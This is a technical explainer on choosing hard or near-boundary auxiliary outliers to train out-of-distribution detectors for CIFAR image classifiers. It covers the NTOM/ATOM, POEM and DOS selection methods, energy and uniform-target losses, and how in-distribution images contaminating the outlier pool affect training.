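# Selecting hard, near-boundary outliers to train out-of-distribution detectors

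## What is outlier exposure, and why select the outliers?

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising that an input belongs to none of the categories a machine-learning model knows. A classifier that sorts small photographs into ten kinds of animal and vehicle will eventually be given a picture of a house number or a patch of brickwork, which it should decline to label. Outlier exposure trains the classifier to do this by adding a large supply of images from elsewhere, which it learns to treat as unfamiliar while it learns to classify its labelled images. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, describe such methods as the most effective in the field. The supply is usually far larger than a training run can use, so most methods select images from it at random. A smaller group selects the images that are hardest for the classifier to distinguish from its own classes, and the question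 is whether this improves detection enough to justify the extra work.

In-distribution (ID) data are inputs of the kind the classifier trained on, and out-of-distribution (OOD) data are test-time inputs that belong to none of its classes. The auxiliary pool is the collection of images from elsewhere, and an outlier is a training example from that pool. Outliers stand in for OOD data during training because nobody knows in advance what inputs a deployed classifier will meet.

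### Why a classifier labels things it has never seen

For an input $x$, a classifier with $K$ classes computes $K$ numbers called logits, $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$F_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The probabilities add up to one, with nothing left for "none of these". They also depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 10, 5 and 5 give the same confidence as logits of 5, 0 and 0, although the second input matched every class less well. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier of animals and vehicles whose top probability was 1.0 for a picture of an animal or vehicle and 0.99 for a photograph of a house number.

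*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives a theorem that explains some of this. It shows that as an input is scaled up, in almost every direction, a ReLU network's probability for one class tends to 1. A ReLU unit outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, so a network built from these units divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear (plus a constant) inside each. An input that keeps being scaled up moves along a straight line and eventually enters a region it never leaves. From there, every logit changes at a constant rate, and one class's logit outgrows the rest. Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not directly cover images, because pixel values have an upper limit. For images, the measured failures are therefore stronger evidence than the proof.

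The usual remedy is to compute an OOD score for each input, where a higher score means the input is more likely to be OOD, and to abstain when the score exceeds a threshold. The simplest score is the negative of the top softmax probability. Engineers can set the threshold using only ID data, typically so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs.

Two numbers measure how well this works. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as ID at that 95% threshold, so lower is better. AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a random ID input. Random guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gives 100%.

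Suppose a detector scores 20 ID images and 5 OOD images. Eighteen of the ID images score below 0.30, one scores 0.40 and one scores 0.70. A threshold just above 0.40 accepts 19 of the 20, or 95%. The OOD images score 0.35, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, so the threshold also accepts one of the five, and FPR95 is 20%. AUROC is the share of the 100 possible OOD-ID pairs in which the OOD image scores higher. The OOD image at 0.35 outscores 18 ID images, the one at 0.60 outscores 19, and the other three outscore all 20. That makes 97 pairs, so AUROC is 97% even though the detector misses a fifth of the OOD images at this threshold.

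FPR95 figures from the paper that introduced outlier exposure are not comparable with those from later papers. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) defines FPR95 the other way round, as the share of ID inputs that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the example above, the detector must catch all five OOD images to reach at least 95%. Two of the 20 ID images then raise a false alarm, so the same detector has an FPR95 of 10% instead of 20%.

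### Three losses

Hendrycks and colleagues add a second term to the ordinary training objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\left[-\log F_y(x)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\left[L_{\text{out}}(x')\right]$$

The first term rewards the correct label $y$ on ID images, and the second penalises wrong behaviour on outliers $x'$, with a weight $\lambda$ (0.5 in their image experiments). There are three common ways to define wrong behaviour.

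The original one uses a **uniform target**. The network should spread its probability evenly over the $K$ classes when it sees an outlier:

$$L_{\text{out}}(x') = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log F_k(x')$$

The OOD score is again the reversed top probability. With this loss, Hendrycks and colleagues raised average AUROC from 89.3% to 97.8% for a ten-class image classifier and from 73.1% to 87.9% for a hundred-class one. The benefit extended to quite different inputs, as when a house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers got better at rejecting emojis. Wan and colleagues object that an even spread is the wrong target, because a school bus resembles a truck more than a cat and a uniform target erases that relation. They propose softer targets taken from the network's own predictions.

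The **extra-class loss** gives the network an output for "none of these", class $K+1$, and labels every outlier with it:

$$L_{\text{out}}(x') = -\log F_{K+1}(x')$$

The probability $F_{K+1}(x)$ is then the OOD score. Hendrycks and colleagues found that this kind of reject class performed worse than the uniform target, but *ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) built its selection method on one, partly reversing that conclusion.

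The **energy loss** restores what softmax discards, the overall size of the logits. Liu and colleagues define the energy of an input as

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)}$$

Large logits mean low energy, so energy itself can serve as the OOD score. The two pictures with near-identical confidence had energies of −11.19 (the ID image) and −7.11 (the house number). Training then widens the gap with two margins, $m_{\text{in}}$ and $m_{\text{out}}$:

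$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\left[\max(0, E(x) - m_{\text{in}})^2\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\left[\max(0, m_{\text{out}} - E(x'))^2\right]$$

This expression replaces the outlier term in the objective. It penalizes ID images whose energy is above $m_{\text{in}}$ and outliers whose energy is below $m_{\text{out}}$. The best margins for the ten-class task were $m_{\text{in}} = -23$ and $m_{\text{out}} = -5$. Reimplementing the loss requires care, because the main text of the energy paper lists the candidate values the other way round. *POEM* (Ming, Fan and Li, 2022), which builds on the same loss, also prints $m_{\text{in}} = -7$ and $m_{\text{out}} = -25$. These two values look transposed, since taken literally they would let both ID images and outliers lie anywhere between −25 and −7 without penalty.

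The choice of loss matters a good deal, even without outlier selection. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the same network on the same unselected outliers with either the uniform target or the energy loss. Switching to the energy loss lowered FPR95 from 8.53% to 3.32% on the ten-class task and from 58.10% to 47.55% on the hundred-class task. Each figure comes from a single training run. When a paper introduces a selection method together with a new loss, its results are therefore weak evidence for the selection method until someone tests the two separately.

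There is also a formal link between the loss and the choice of outliers. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* works out the best score the energy loss can reach (*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) writes $p(i|x)$ for the probability that $x$ is ID):

$$-E^*(x) = p(i|x)\,(m_{\text{out}} - m_{\text{in}}) - m_{\text{out}}$$

The negative energy increases with $p(i|x)$, so ranking inputs by negative energy is the same as ranking them by that probability. But the probability is defined over a mixture of ID data and the outliers used in training, so the ideal detector depends on which outliers are used.

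### The usual data

Nearly all the experiments on selection use CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as ID data. Each has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32 × 32 pixels, divided into ten classes in CIFAR-10 and a hundred in CIFAR-100. Researchers normally average results over six OOD test sets: SVHN (house numbers), Textures, Places365, two versions of LSUN (one cropped, one resized) and iSUN. Four of the six contain photographs of scenes, so the average overstates the overall performance of a detector that is especially good at detecting scenes.

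The outlier pool was originally 80 Million Tiny Images. Torralba, Fergus and Freeman, in *80 million tiny images*, describe 79,302,017 web pictures, each loosely labelled with one of 75,062 English nouns. The two CIFAR sets are labelled subsets of it, so users had to remove the CIFAR images first, and some lookalikes remained. Its creators at MIT and New York University withdrew the dataset in the summer of 2020. According to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, it contained racist and sexist labels and pornographic pictures, and the creators asked researchers to delete their copies. In a statement reprinted by The Next Web (2020), they explained that the pictures were too many and too small to check by hand. They also ruled out restoring the dataset, as Silicon Republic's *80m images used to train AI pulled* reported.

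Two pools replaced it. One is TI-300K, a cleaned subset of 300,000 images that Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich provide in their code repository, *outlier exposure*. They removed images of CIFAR, Places and LSUN classes and images with divisive metadata. The other is ImageNet-RC, which consists of random 32 × 32 crops from 1,281,167 ImageNet images of 64 × 64 pixels. Some ImageNet classes overlap with CIFAR classes, but Chen and colleagues argue that a random crop will rarely contain the object.

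Changing the outlier pool can affect results more than most changes of method, so results from different pools should not be ranked together. With random outliers, the uniform target and the same network, Chen and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 49.21% on CIFAR-100 using Tiny Images and 18.52% using ImageNet-RC. On CIFAR-10, FPR95 was instead lower with Tiny Images, at 3.66%, than with ImageNet-RC, at 9.70%.

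### The two-dimensional picture

Chen and colleagues and Ming and colleagues both explain selection with a drawing. In Ming and colleagues' drawing, three round clusters of points on a plane represent the ID classes. Outliers are scattered evenly over the rest of the plane, at least two standard deviations from every cluster's centre. The detector has to learn a boundary around the clusters.

Most of the scattered points give little information about where the line should go. In a square 20 standard deviations wide, with the three clusters well apart, only about 13% of the outliers lie between two and three standard deviations from a cluster's centre. A loose line, far outside the clusters, already puts most of the others on the correct side. But it would still accept OOD data that fell between the line and the clusters, and only outliers in that gap can move the line closer to the clusters.

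Under the energy loss, an outlier whose energy already exceeds $m_{\text{out}}$ contributes nothing. Under the extra-class loss, the pull on the outlier logit is proportional to $1 - F_{K+1}(x')$, so an outlier with a score of 0.999 pulls one five-hundredth as hard as one with a score of 0.5. Chen and colleagues checked how common these high-scoring outliers are. They trained on CIFAR-10 with random outliers, which they also perturbed adversarially, and scored 400,000 images from the pool at intervals during the 100 passes through the training data. By pass 30, scores close to 1 dominated, and the imbalance grew with further training.

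The claim under test is therefore that training on a few outliers near the boundary improves a detector more than training on many outliers far from it. Ming and colleagues even call most outliers uninformative.

Selecting outliers near the boundary may help less than the picture suggests, because real images have thousands of dimensions and the OOD data need not come from the same side as the outliers that were hardest to reject. Hendrycks and colleagues had already tried giving difficult outliers more weight. Detection of the hardest anomalies improved, but detection of plain noise got slightly worse, and they concluded that a detector does not necessarily learn everything it needs from hard examples. Variety mattered as well. When they trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from 30 CIFAR-100 classes instead of ten, average precision (the area under the precision-recall curve) rose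 from 78.5% to 85.1%. Using 50 classes added only 0.2 points. They also found that 50,000 random images from the Tiny Images pool worked almost as well as their usual, much larger sample. So most of the pool was indeed redundant, but a modest random sample worked well without any selection.

### Hard outliers and near-boundary outliers

A hard outlier has a low OOD score, meaning that the current model classifies it as ID data or comes close to doing so. A near-boundary outlier lies close to the model's boundary between ID and OOD data, on either side. Much of the literature treats the two terms as interchangeable, but an outlier that the model confidently classifies as ID is hard without being near the boundary.

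Ming and colleagues make closeness precise. Their model gives each image an outlier logit, positive for "outlier" and negative for "ID", with zero meaning even odds. The boundary score is minus the absolute value of that logit, so it is highest at zero. Three invented outliers show the difference:

| Outlier | Outlier logit | Probability of "outlier" | Boundary score | Place by hardness | Place by boundary score |
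|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | 0.02 | −4 | 1st | 2nd |
| B | 0.2 | 0.55 | −0.2 | 2nd | 1st |
| C | 5 | 0.99 | −5 | 3rd | 3rd |

A rule that selects the hardest outlier takes A, while one that selects the outlier nearest the boundary takes B. Chen and colleagues rank outliers by OOD score and train on a block near the hard end, optionally skipping the very hardest. Ming and colleagues take the outliers with the highest boundary scores. The two orderings are identical if the model puts every outlier on the correct side of the boundary. They differ when some outliers fall well inside the ID region, either because the model is still poor or because the image actually shows one of the ID classes.

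## How does confidence-ranked selection work?

Confidence-ranked selection trains on outliers that currently have low OOD scores, instead of random ones. Chen and colleagues proposed it after they saw that the scores of random outliers quickly clustered near 1, where the gradient magnitude for the outlier logit, $1 - F_{K+1}(x')$, is close to zero.

Suppose a batch holds 128 outliers, of which 120 score 0.999 and eight score 0.5. The 120 easy outliers contribute 0.12 to the total pull on the outlier logit, and the other eight contribute 4. The easy outliers therefore have little effect on the direction of the update, but they shrink it because the loss is averaged over the batch. The average pull is 0.03, compared with 0.5 for a batch of outliers that all score 0.5. A larger weight $\lambda$ on the outlier term could restore the size of the update, but the update would still depend mostly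 on eight images. Selection replaces the 120 easy outliers with harder ones that contribute more to the update.

### The algorithm

NTOM, short for Natural Training with informative Outlier Mining, is the plain version of the method. (ATOM, the adversarial version, selects outliers in the same way and then perturbs half of them.) It repeats five steps in every epoch, meaning every pass through the ID training images:

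1. Draw $N$ candidates at random from the auxiliary pool.
2. Compute the OOD score $F_{K+1}$ of each candidate with the current network.
3. Sort the candidates from the lowest score (hardest) to the highest (easiest).
4. Skip the first $qN$ candidates and keep the next $n$.
5. Train for one epoch on the ID images and the $n$ outliers, using the extra-class loss.

The next epoch starts with a new draw, and the old selection plays no further part.

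For both CIFAR datasets, Chen and colleagues trained for 100 epochs with $N$ = 400,000, $n$ = 100,000, and batches of 64 ID images and 128 outliers. The selected outliers outnumber the ID images two to one, as they do in each batch, so the network trains on each selected outlier once per epoch. The offset $q$ can range from 0 to 0.75. At $q$ = 0.125, their choice for CIFAR-10, NTOM skips the 50,000 hardest candidates and trains on those ranked 50,001 to 150,000.

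Chen and colleagues chose $n$ so that their method would use as many outliers per epoch as ordinary outlier exposure. Comparing NTOM with random selection at these settings therefore tests which outliers to use, but not whether a few near-boundary outliers beat many easy ones. NTOM also keeps a quarter of the candidates regardless of their scores, so if nearly all of them score above 0.99, the selected block will be mostly easy outliers.

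The size of the pool also affects how often the same image can be selected. A hundred draws of 400,000 images from the 79 million Tiny Images reach only about 40% of the pool, and each image is scored about 0.5 times on average over the whole run. An outlier that the network got badly wrong will usually not be drawn again. In ImageNet-RC, which has under 1.3 million source images, each image comes up about 31 times, though in different crops.

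The ranking also goes out of date during an epoch, because an outlier that was hard at the start may be easy after roughly 780 weight updates. In the first epoch, the ranking means very little because the network is untrained. *DOS* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) mostly avoids outdated rankings by selecting outliers within each mini-batch. NTOM could do the same without scoring more candidates. Its 400,000 candidates, spread over an epoch, come to 512 per batch, of which it would keep 128.

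### Sixteen outliers and three selections

An invented example shows how much the offset changes the selection. Suppose $N$ = 16 and $n$ = 4, and the network gives the candidates the scores below. The log-odds column gives $\log\frac{s}{1-s}$ for each score $s$. The last column shows which four candidates have the highest boundary scores, and are therefore selected, when the log-odds is used as the outlier logit.

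| Rank | OOD score | Log-odds | $q$ = 0 | $q$ = 0.125 | Closest to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | −4.60 | selected | | |
| 2 | 0.03 | −3.48 | selected | | |
| 3 | 0.08 | −2.44 | selected | selected | |
| 4 | 0.20 | −1.39 | selected | selected | |
| 5 | 0.38 | −0.49 | | selected | selected |
| 6 | 0.47 | −0.12 | | selected | selected |
| 7 | 0.56 | 0.24 | | | selected |
| 8 | 0.70 | 0.85 | | | selected |
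| 9 | 0.85 | 1.73 | | | |
| 10 | 0.93 | 2.59 | | | |
| 11 | 0.97 | 3.48 | | | |
| 12 | 0.985 | 4.18 | | | |
| 13 | 0.993 | 4.95 | | | |
| 14 | 0.997 | 5.81 | | | |
| 15 | 0.999 | 6.91 | | | |
| 16 | 0.9995 | 7.60 | | | |

With $q$ = 0.125, NTOM skips 0.125 × 16 = 2 candidates and trains on ranks 3 to 6. With $q$ = 0, it trains on ranks 1 to 4. The network assigns each of those four at least an 80% probability of being ID data, and the hardest 99%. Selection by closeness to the boundary takes ranks 5 to 8, so it shares no outliers with the $q$ = 0 selection.

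At $q$ = 0, the method favours outliers that the network misclassifies with confidence, so Chen and colleagues describe it poorly when they say it chooses outliers about which the detector is uncertain. The gradient argument also favours these outliers over those near the boundary. The average pull on the outlier logit is 0.92 at $q$ = 0, 0.72 at $q$ = 0.125, 0.47 for the four candidates nearest the boundary, and 0.37 over all 16 candidates, which is what random selection would give on average. Skipping the hardest candidates therefore reduces the gradient, but it is done because some of them may be ID images that ended up in the pool.

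An offset of 0.25 would pick ranks 5 to 8 here, which are the four near-boundary candidates. This works only because four of the 16 candidates score well below 0.5. Later in training there might be only one such candidate, and the same offset would then skip past the boundary and select outliers that the network already rejects. A fixed offset cannot adjust for this change, which is partly why Ming and colleagues select by boundary score. They call NTOM's kind of selection greedy because it uses the current model's ranking without exploring alternatives.

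The boundary's location depends on the chosen threshold. In the table, the boundary is at even odds, but a deployed detector uses whatever threshold accepts 95% of ID images. If that threshold were 0.1, the four candidates nearest to it in log-odds would be ranks 2 to 5, much closer to what NTOM picks.

### Thirty years of hard examples

The idea comes from face detection. In *Learning and Example Selection for Object and Pattern Detection*, Sung (1996) trained a small neural network to decide whether a 19 × 19 pixel window of a photograph contained a face. Collecting faces was manageable, but non-faces were a problem because nearly every window of every photograph is one. Sung started with a small set of non-faces, trained the network, ran it on pictures without faces, added its false detections to the training set and trained it again. Rowley, Baluja and Kanade used the same procedure in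 *Human Face Detection in Visual Scenes* (1995), and Sung reports that they needed only 9,000 non-face examples.

Sung also ran a control, which makes the thesis more useful here than most later work. One system trained on 4,150 face patterns and over 40,000 non-faces, about 6,000 of which came from the second of two selection cycles. The control trained on the same faces and 40,000 random non-faces. On 23 cluttered pictures containing 147 faces, the system with selected examples made 13 false detections and missed 23 faces, while the control made 44 false detections and missed 15 faces. Selection lowered the total number of errors from 59 to 36. Part of the difference may be that the system with selected examples was stricter, since Sung did not adjust the two to miss equally many faces. FPR95 avoids this problem by fixing the share of ID inputs that the detector accepts.

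Sung also justified the procedure in the thesis, starting from active learning, in which a learner selects the examples that should reduce its expected error the most. Computing that reduction is usually intractable, so Sung simplified the rule to choosing examples where the current estimate is most uncertain. Sung then replaced uncertainty with actual mistakes, which are easy to observe when the labels are known. This last step assumes that a model is uncertain where it is wrong, and Sung warned that this may not always hold. The assumption fails for ranks 1 and 2 in the table above.

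Hard-example selection became standard in object detection, where the imbalance between background and objects can be extreme. Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016) write in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* that a detector that scans every position in an image may face 100,000 background examples for each object. They also recount a proof by Felzenszwalb and colleagues for support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes with as wide a margin as possible. The proof shows that training on a small working set, while repeatedly adding examples that violate the margin and dropping those safely beyond it, leads to the same solution as training on all the examples.

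The proof does not apply to NTOM. A support vector machine's loss is exactly zero for an example beyond the margin, so dropping that example does not change the solution. Under the extra-class loss, every outlier adds at least a little to the total loss. The energy loss is closer to the support vector case, because an outlier with high enough energy has zero loss. But a deep network has no single best solution that training is sure to reach, and an outlier with zero loss now may have a positive loss after the next update.

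Selecting hard examples can work better than training on everything, even though easy examples that produce almost no gradient should have little influence anyway. Shrivastava and colleagues tested this in object detection with online hard example mining. At every weight update, their method computes the loss of about 2,000 candidate regions in each of two images and keeps the 64 with the highest loss from each. For comparison, they trained the same detector on batches of 2,048 regions without selection and retuned the learning rate. With one image per update, so that the large batch could hold essentially all its regions, mean average precision (the usual accuracy measure for object detectors) was 67.5%, while selecting 128 regions gave 69.7%. With two images per update, the figures were 68.7% and 69.9%.

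The objection is partly right, since the large batch did better than a random small one by about a point, but selection added more. This may be because many tiny gradients still add up when easy examples outnumber hard ones by hundreds to one. It is less clear how far the result applies to outlier exposure, because an object detector encounters the same sort of background at test time as in training (streets, walls, grass), and an OOD detector may not.

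Ranking by loss alone would also fill the batch with near-copies of one mistake, because overlapping regions of an image tend to have high losses together. Shrivastava and colleagues therefore keep the region with the highest loss and remove others that overlap it heavily. NTOM has no such step. Jiang and colleagues grouped the TI-300K pool into six clusters of similar images and found that confidence-ranked selection took nearly twice as many outliers from one cluster as from another. They therefore cluster the candidates in each batch and take the hardest outlier from each cluster. Their evidence that uneven selection does harm is more indirect, because they compared even selection across the six clusters with selection from a single cluster, which is far more lopsided than anything the ranking produced.

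### Reweighting the whole pool

Li and Vasconcelos (2020), in *Background Data Resampling for Outlier-Aware Classification*, took the same history in another direction. They wanted a compact subset of the pool that would train a detector as good as the full pool does, mainly to save storage and computation. Trying out every subset is impossible, so they give each outlier $i$ a weight $w_i \geq 0$ and adjust the weights by gradient steps. The outlier term becomes a weighted average,

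$$L_{\text{out}}(\theta, w) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, \ell_i(\theta)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $\ell_i$ is the uniform-target loss on outlier $i$, less a constant. A high $\ell_i$ means that the network confidently assigns the outlier to some ID class.

Li and Vasconcelos found that training stalls within a few iterations if the outlier weights and the network's parameters are both chosen to lower the loss. The quickest way to lower a weighted average loss is to put all the weight on the outliers whose loss is already low, which are the easiest ones. The network has almost nothing to learn from these, so it hardly changes, and neither do the weights.

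Their solution is to make the two steps compete. All weights start at 1, and the network starts out already trained on the ID data. Each iteration lowers the total loss by changing $\theta$ and then raises the outlier loss by changing $w$. The direction of the weight step follows from differentiating the average:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{out}}}{\partial w_i} = \frac{\ell_i - L_{\text{out}}}{\sum_j w_j}$$

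An outlier's weight rises when its loss is above the current weighted average and falls when its loss is below it. Outliers that stay hard over many iterations build up large weights, whereas NTOM selects outliers using a single score from the current network.

The final weights determine the chance of selection. For a target of $m$ images, Li and Vasconcelos include each outlier independently with probability

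$$p_i = \min\left(1,\ \frac{m\, w_i}{\sum_j w_j}\right)$$

If $m$ is a tenth of the pool, an outlier with average weight has a 10% chance of selection, one with five times the average weight has a 50% chance, and one with ten times the average is certain to be selected. Moderately easy outliers can still be selected, which gives the subset some of the variety that a strict cut-off removes. The subset is also reusable. Training three other architectures on a subset selected with one network gave better detection than training them on a random subset of equal size.

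Reversing the weight step means the competing version no longer optimises for the original goal, a subset that reproduces the results of the full pool. Its justification therefore has to come from experiments rather than theory.

It also has no counterpart to the offset $q$, so an outlier's chance of selection rises with its weight. Li and Vasconcelos drew their outliers from ImageNet, and for CIFAR-10 the five classes that gained most from the reweighting were sorrel (a type of horse), tabby, airliner, Egyptian cat and convertible. They regard this as a sensible preference for images close to the ID data. But CIFAR-10 has classes for horses, cats, airplanes and automobiles, so the training penalises a classifier for correctly and confidently labelling a tabby as a cat.

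## What if the hardest outliers are really in-distribution?

Any rule that favours hard outliers can select in-distribution (ID) images by mistake. For example, a cat classifier gives an unlabelled photograph of a cat a very low OOD score, so a ranking by difficulty places it near the top. The presence of such ID images in the auxiliary pool is called contamination. It makes the training contradictory, because the labelled cats push the network towards "cat" while the unlabelled ones push it towards "none of these". OOD scores for cats then rise, so the threshold must rise to keep accepting 95% of ID images, and the detector accepts more OOD images as a result.

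A random selection has the same level of contamination as the pool. Ranking increases the contamination, and a better classifier increases it further because it gives a low score to more of the cats hidden in the pool.

### A pool with 1% contamination

Suppose that 4,000 of 400,000 candidates are ID images and that all of them rank among the hardest 40,000.

| Selection | Outliers selected | ID images among them | Contamination |
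|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100,000 | about 1,000 | 1% |
| $q$ = 0 | 100,000 | 4,000 | 4% |
| Hardest tenth only | 40,000 | 4,000 | 10% |
| $q$ = 0.125 | 100,000 | 0 | 0% |

A rule that keeps a fraction $s$ of the candidate outliers can multiply the proportion that are really in-distribution by up to $1/s$. The risk is therefore greatest when the rule keeps only a small set of very hard outliers.

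The ID images also have a disproportionate influence. If they score 0.01 and the other 96,000 outliers selected at $q$ = 0 score 0.9, the ID images supply 29% of the total pull on the outlier logit. Random selection would give them about the same share, because the easy outliers in a random sample pull little. But the total pull would be only about a quarter as strong, while the labelled cats would pull as hard as before.

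An offset of 0.125 removes all the contamination in this example, but 46,000 of the 50,000 candidates it skips are genuine outliers, the hardest in the pool. In a real pool, some ID images will probably also score high enough to survive the offset, since a CIFAR-100 classifier mislabels about a quarter of its own test images.

### What the offset experiments found

Chen and colleagues trained ATOM with five offsets on three ID datasets, using Tiny Images as the pool. These are the FPR95 figures on unperturbed test images:

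| ID data | $q$ = 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | **0.07** | 1.30 | 1.36 | 2.11 | 2.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.24 | **1.69** | 2.34 | 4.03 | 5.35 |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.38 | **26.91** | 32.43 | 32.30 | 38.56 |

Each figure comes from one training run, so the CIFAR-10 differences at the low offsets may be noise. The 17-point drop on CIFAR-100 between $q$ = 0 and $q$ = 0.125 is much less likely to be noise.

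Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to the CIFAR-like pictures left in Tiny Images. For SVHN, whose house numbers have little in common with that pool, the hardest outliers were the best ones to train on. With ImageNet-RC as the pool, which should contain far fewer recognisable CIFAR objects, $q$ = 0 was also best for all three datasets. Together, these results make a good case that the best offset depends on the overlap between the pool and the ID classes, although nobody counted the ID images in either pool.

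The CIFAR-100 results fit poorly with the claim that hard outliers are the useful ones. With random outliers and the same adversarial training, FPR95 was 51.50%, worse than at any of the five offsets. Even $q$ = 0.75, which trains on the easiest quarter of the candidates, gave an FPR95 13 percentage points lower. Difficulty cannot explain this improvement, but one possible reason is that the easiest quarter contains almost no ID images, while a random sample contains about the same proportion of them as the full candidate pool. On CIFAR-10, the easiest quarter did worse than random outliers (5.35% against 2.65%), as expected if hard outliers are more useful.

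### Choosing the offset without the test data

To choose $q$ without relying on the test results, Chen and colleagues used 10,000 held-out Tiny Images as stand-ins for OOD data. They averaged FPR95 over four versions of the images: clean, corrupted (e.g. with blur or noise), adversarially perturbed, and both corrupted and perturbed. The resulting values of $q$ were 0 for SVHN, 0.125 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for CIFAR-100.

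At $q$ = 0.5, ATOM trains on candidates ranked 200,001 to 300,000, the third quarter of the list, which are all easier than the median. So although ATOM is known for selecting hard outliers, its main CIFAR-100 result comes from training on fairly easy ones.

The choice of 0.5 depended on the altered images. On the clean validation images alone, 0.25 would have been chosen, with an FPR95 of 34.66% against 35.04% for 0.5. Neither value was the best on the clean test sets, where 0.125 beat 0.5 by more than five points.

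Validation images from the pool have a further weakness, because some of them may also be ID images. If a detector correctly accepts a cat, this is counted as a false acceptance, while a detector that has learned to reject cats is scored as correct. Chen and colleagues make the same point about training in their theoretical analysis, where ID images in the pool can favour bad detectors over good ones.

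A wrong offset can noticeably worsen detection even when the pool is fairly clean. Ming and colleagues reran NTOM with ImageNet-RC at two offsets. On CIFAR-10, FPR95 was 4.38% at $q$ = 0 and 7.21% at $q$ = 0.125, and on CIFAR-100 it was 19.96% and 23.06%. Carrying over $q$ = 0.125, the CIFAR-10 setting from Tiny Images, would have raised FPR95 by about three points on each dataset. Ming and colleagues present POEM's lack of such an offset as an advantage.

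Inspecting the hardest candidates is more direct. If someone checks 200 random images from the hardest tenth and finds 20 that show an ID class, contamination in that tenth is roughly 6% to 14%. In the 1% example, the same check on 200 images from the whole pool would find only about two ID images, too few for a useful estimate. Inspection also shows where in the ranking ID images become rare, and the offset needs to match that point.

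Statistical correction is another option. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) deals with a similar problem in models that match images to text, where the "outliers" are words from a large corpus and some of the words describe ID classes. It treats the corpus as a mixture. If $c$ is the ID share, the average of any quantity $\ell$ over the genuine outliers follows from two averages that can be measured:

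$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{genuine}}[\ell] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{pool}}[\ell] - c\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[\ell]}{1-c}$$

The correction needs $c$, but it doesn't need to identify individual ID items. Estimating $c$ normally requires labelled training data, which that setting lacks. An image classifier trained by outlier exposure has such data, so $c$ is easier to estimate there.

### Training that tolerates contamination

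Instead of skipping suspicious outliers, a method can change how the network learns from them. Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, proposed training on "wild" data, the unlabelled mixture of ID and OOD inputs that a deployed classifier receives. Their method, WOODS, maximises the share of OOD inputs that the detector rejects, subject to limits on classification error and on the share of ID inputs that it rejects. The limits make a mixed pool usable. For a pool with contamination $c$,

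$$R_{\text{pool}} = c\,R_{\text{ID}} + (1-c)\,R_{\text{genuine}}$$

where each $R$ is a rejection rate. Labelled ID images show whether $R_{\text{ID}}$ stays below, say, 5%. With that rate capped, the main way left to reject more of the pool is to reject more of the genuine outliers.

Fukuda and Aizawa (2024), in *Taylor Outlier Exposure*, change only the loss. To limit the uniform-target loss on images that the network confidently assigns to one class, they replace the logarithm of each class probability $p$ with the first $t$ terms of its Taylor series around $p = 1$:

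$$-\log p = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^n}{n} \;\approx\; \sum_{n=1}^{t} \frac{(1-p)^n}{n}$$

Fukuda and Aizawa print $n!$ in place of $n$, presumably by mistake, because factorials would make terms beyond about the tenth negligible, yet they tune $t$ between 30 and 300. As $p$ approaches zero, the full logarithm grows without limit, but the shortened series levels off, at about 4 for $t$ = 30. The shortened series' gradient with respect to $p$ equals the full logarithm's gradient times $1-(1-p)^t$, which is close to zero when $p$ is tiny.

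Take a ten-class network and two invented images. The network gives a hidden cat a top probability of 0.9991 and every other class 0.0001. It gives a genuine outlier a top probability of 0.55 and every other class 0.05. With $t$ = 30, the change has these effects:

| | Hidden cat | Genuine outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, full logarithm | 8.29 | 2.76 |
| Loss, shortened series | 3.59 | 2.67 |
| Downward pull on the top logit, full logarithm | 0.90 | 0.45 |
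| Downward pull on the top logit, shortened series | 0.003 | 0.34 |

The cat's pull almost disappears, while the genuine outlier keeps about three-quarters of its own.

To test this, Fukuda and Aizawa moved half of the CIFAR training images into the auxiliary pool and mixed them with TI-300K in fixed proportions. They fine-tuned a pre-trained network on random batches from the mixture and averaged FPR95 over six OOD test sets and five random seeds:

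| ID data | Method | 0% contamination | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Uniform target | 4.31 | 4.57 | 6.63 | 16.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | WOODS | 4.41 | 4.56 | 5.80 | 11.89 |
| CIFAR-10 | Shortened series | 4.28 | 4.46 | 5.22 | 8.67 |
| CIFAR-100 | Uniform target | 50.14 | 50.54 | 57.78 | 78.01 |
| CIFAR-100 | WOODS | 47.75 | 45.45 | 47.96 | 59.87 |
| CIFAR-100 | Shortened series | 41.48 | 42.08 | 42.83 | 50.85 |

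The shortened series helps most in heavily contaminated pools. Ordinary outlier exposure is surprisingly robust to light contamination, losing less than half a point on either dataset at 10% contamination.

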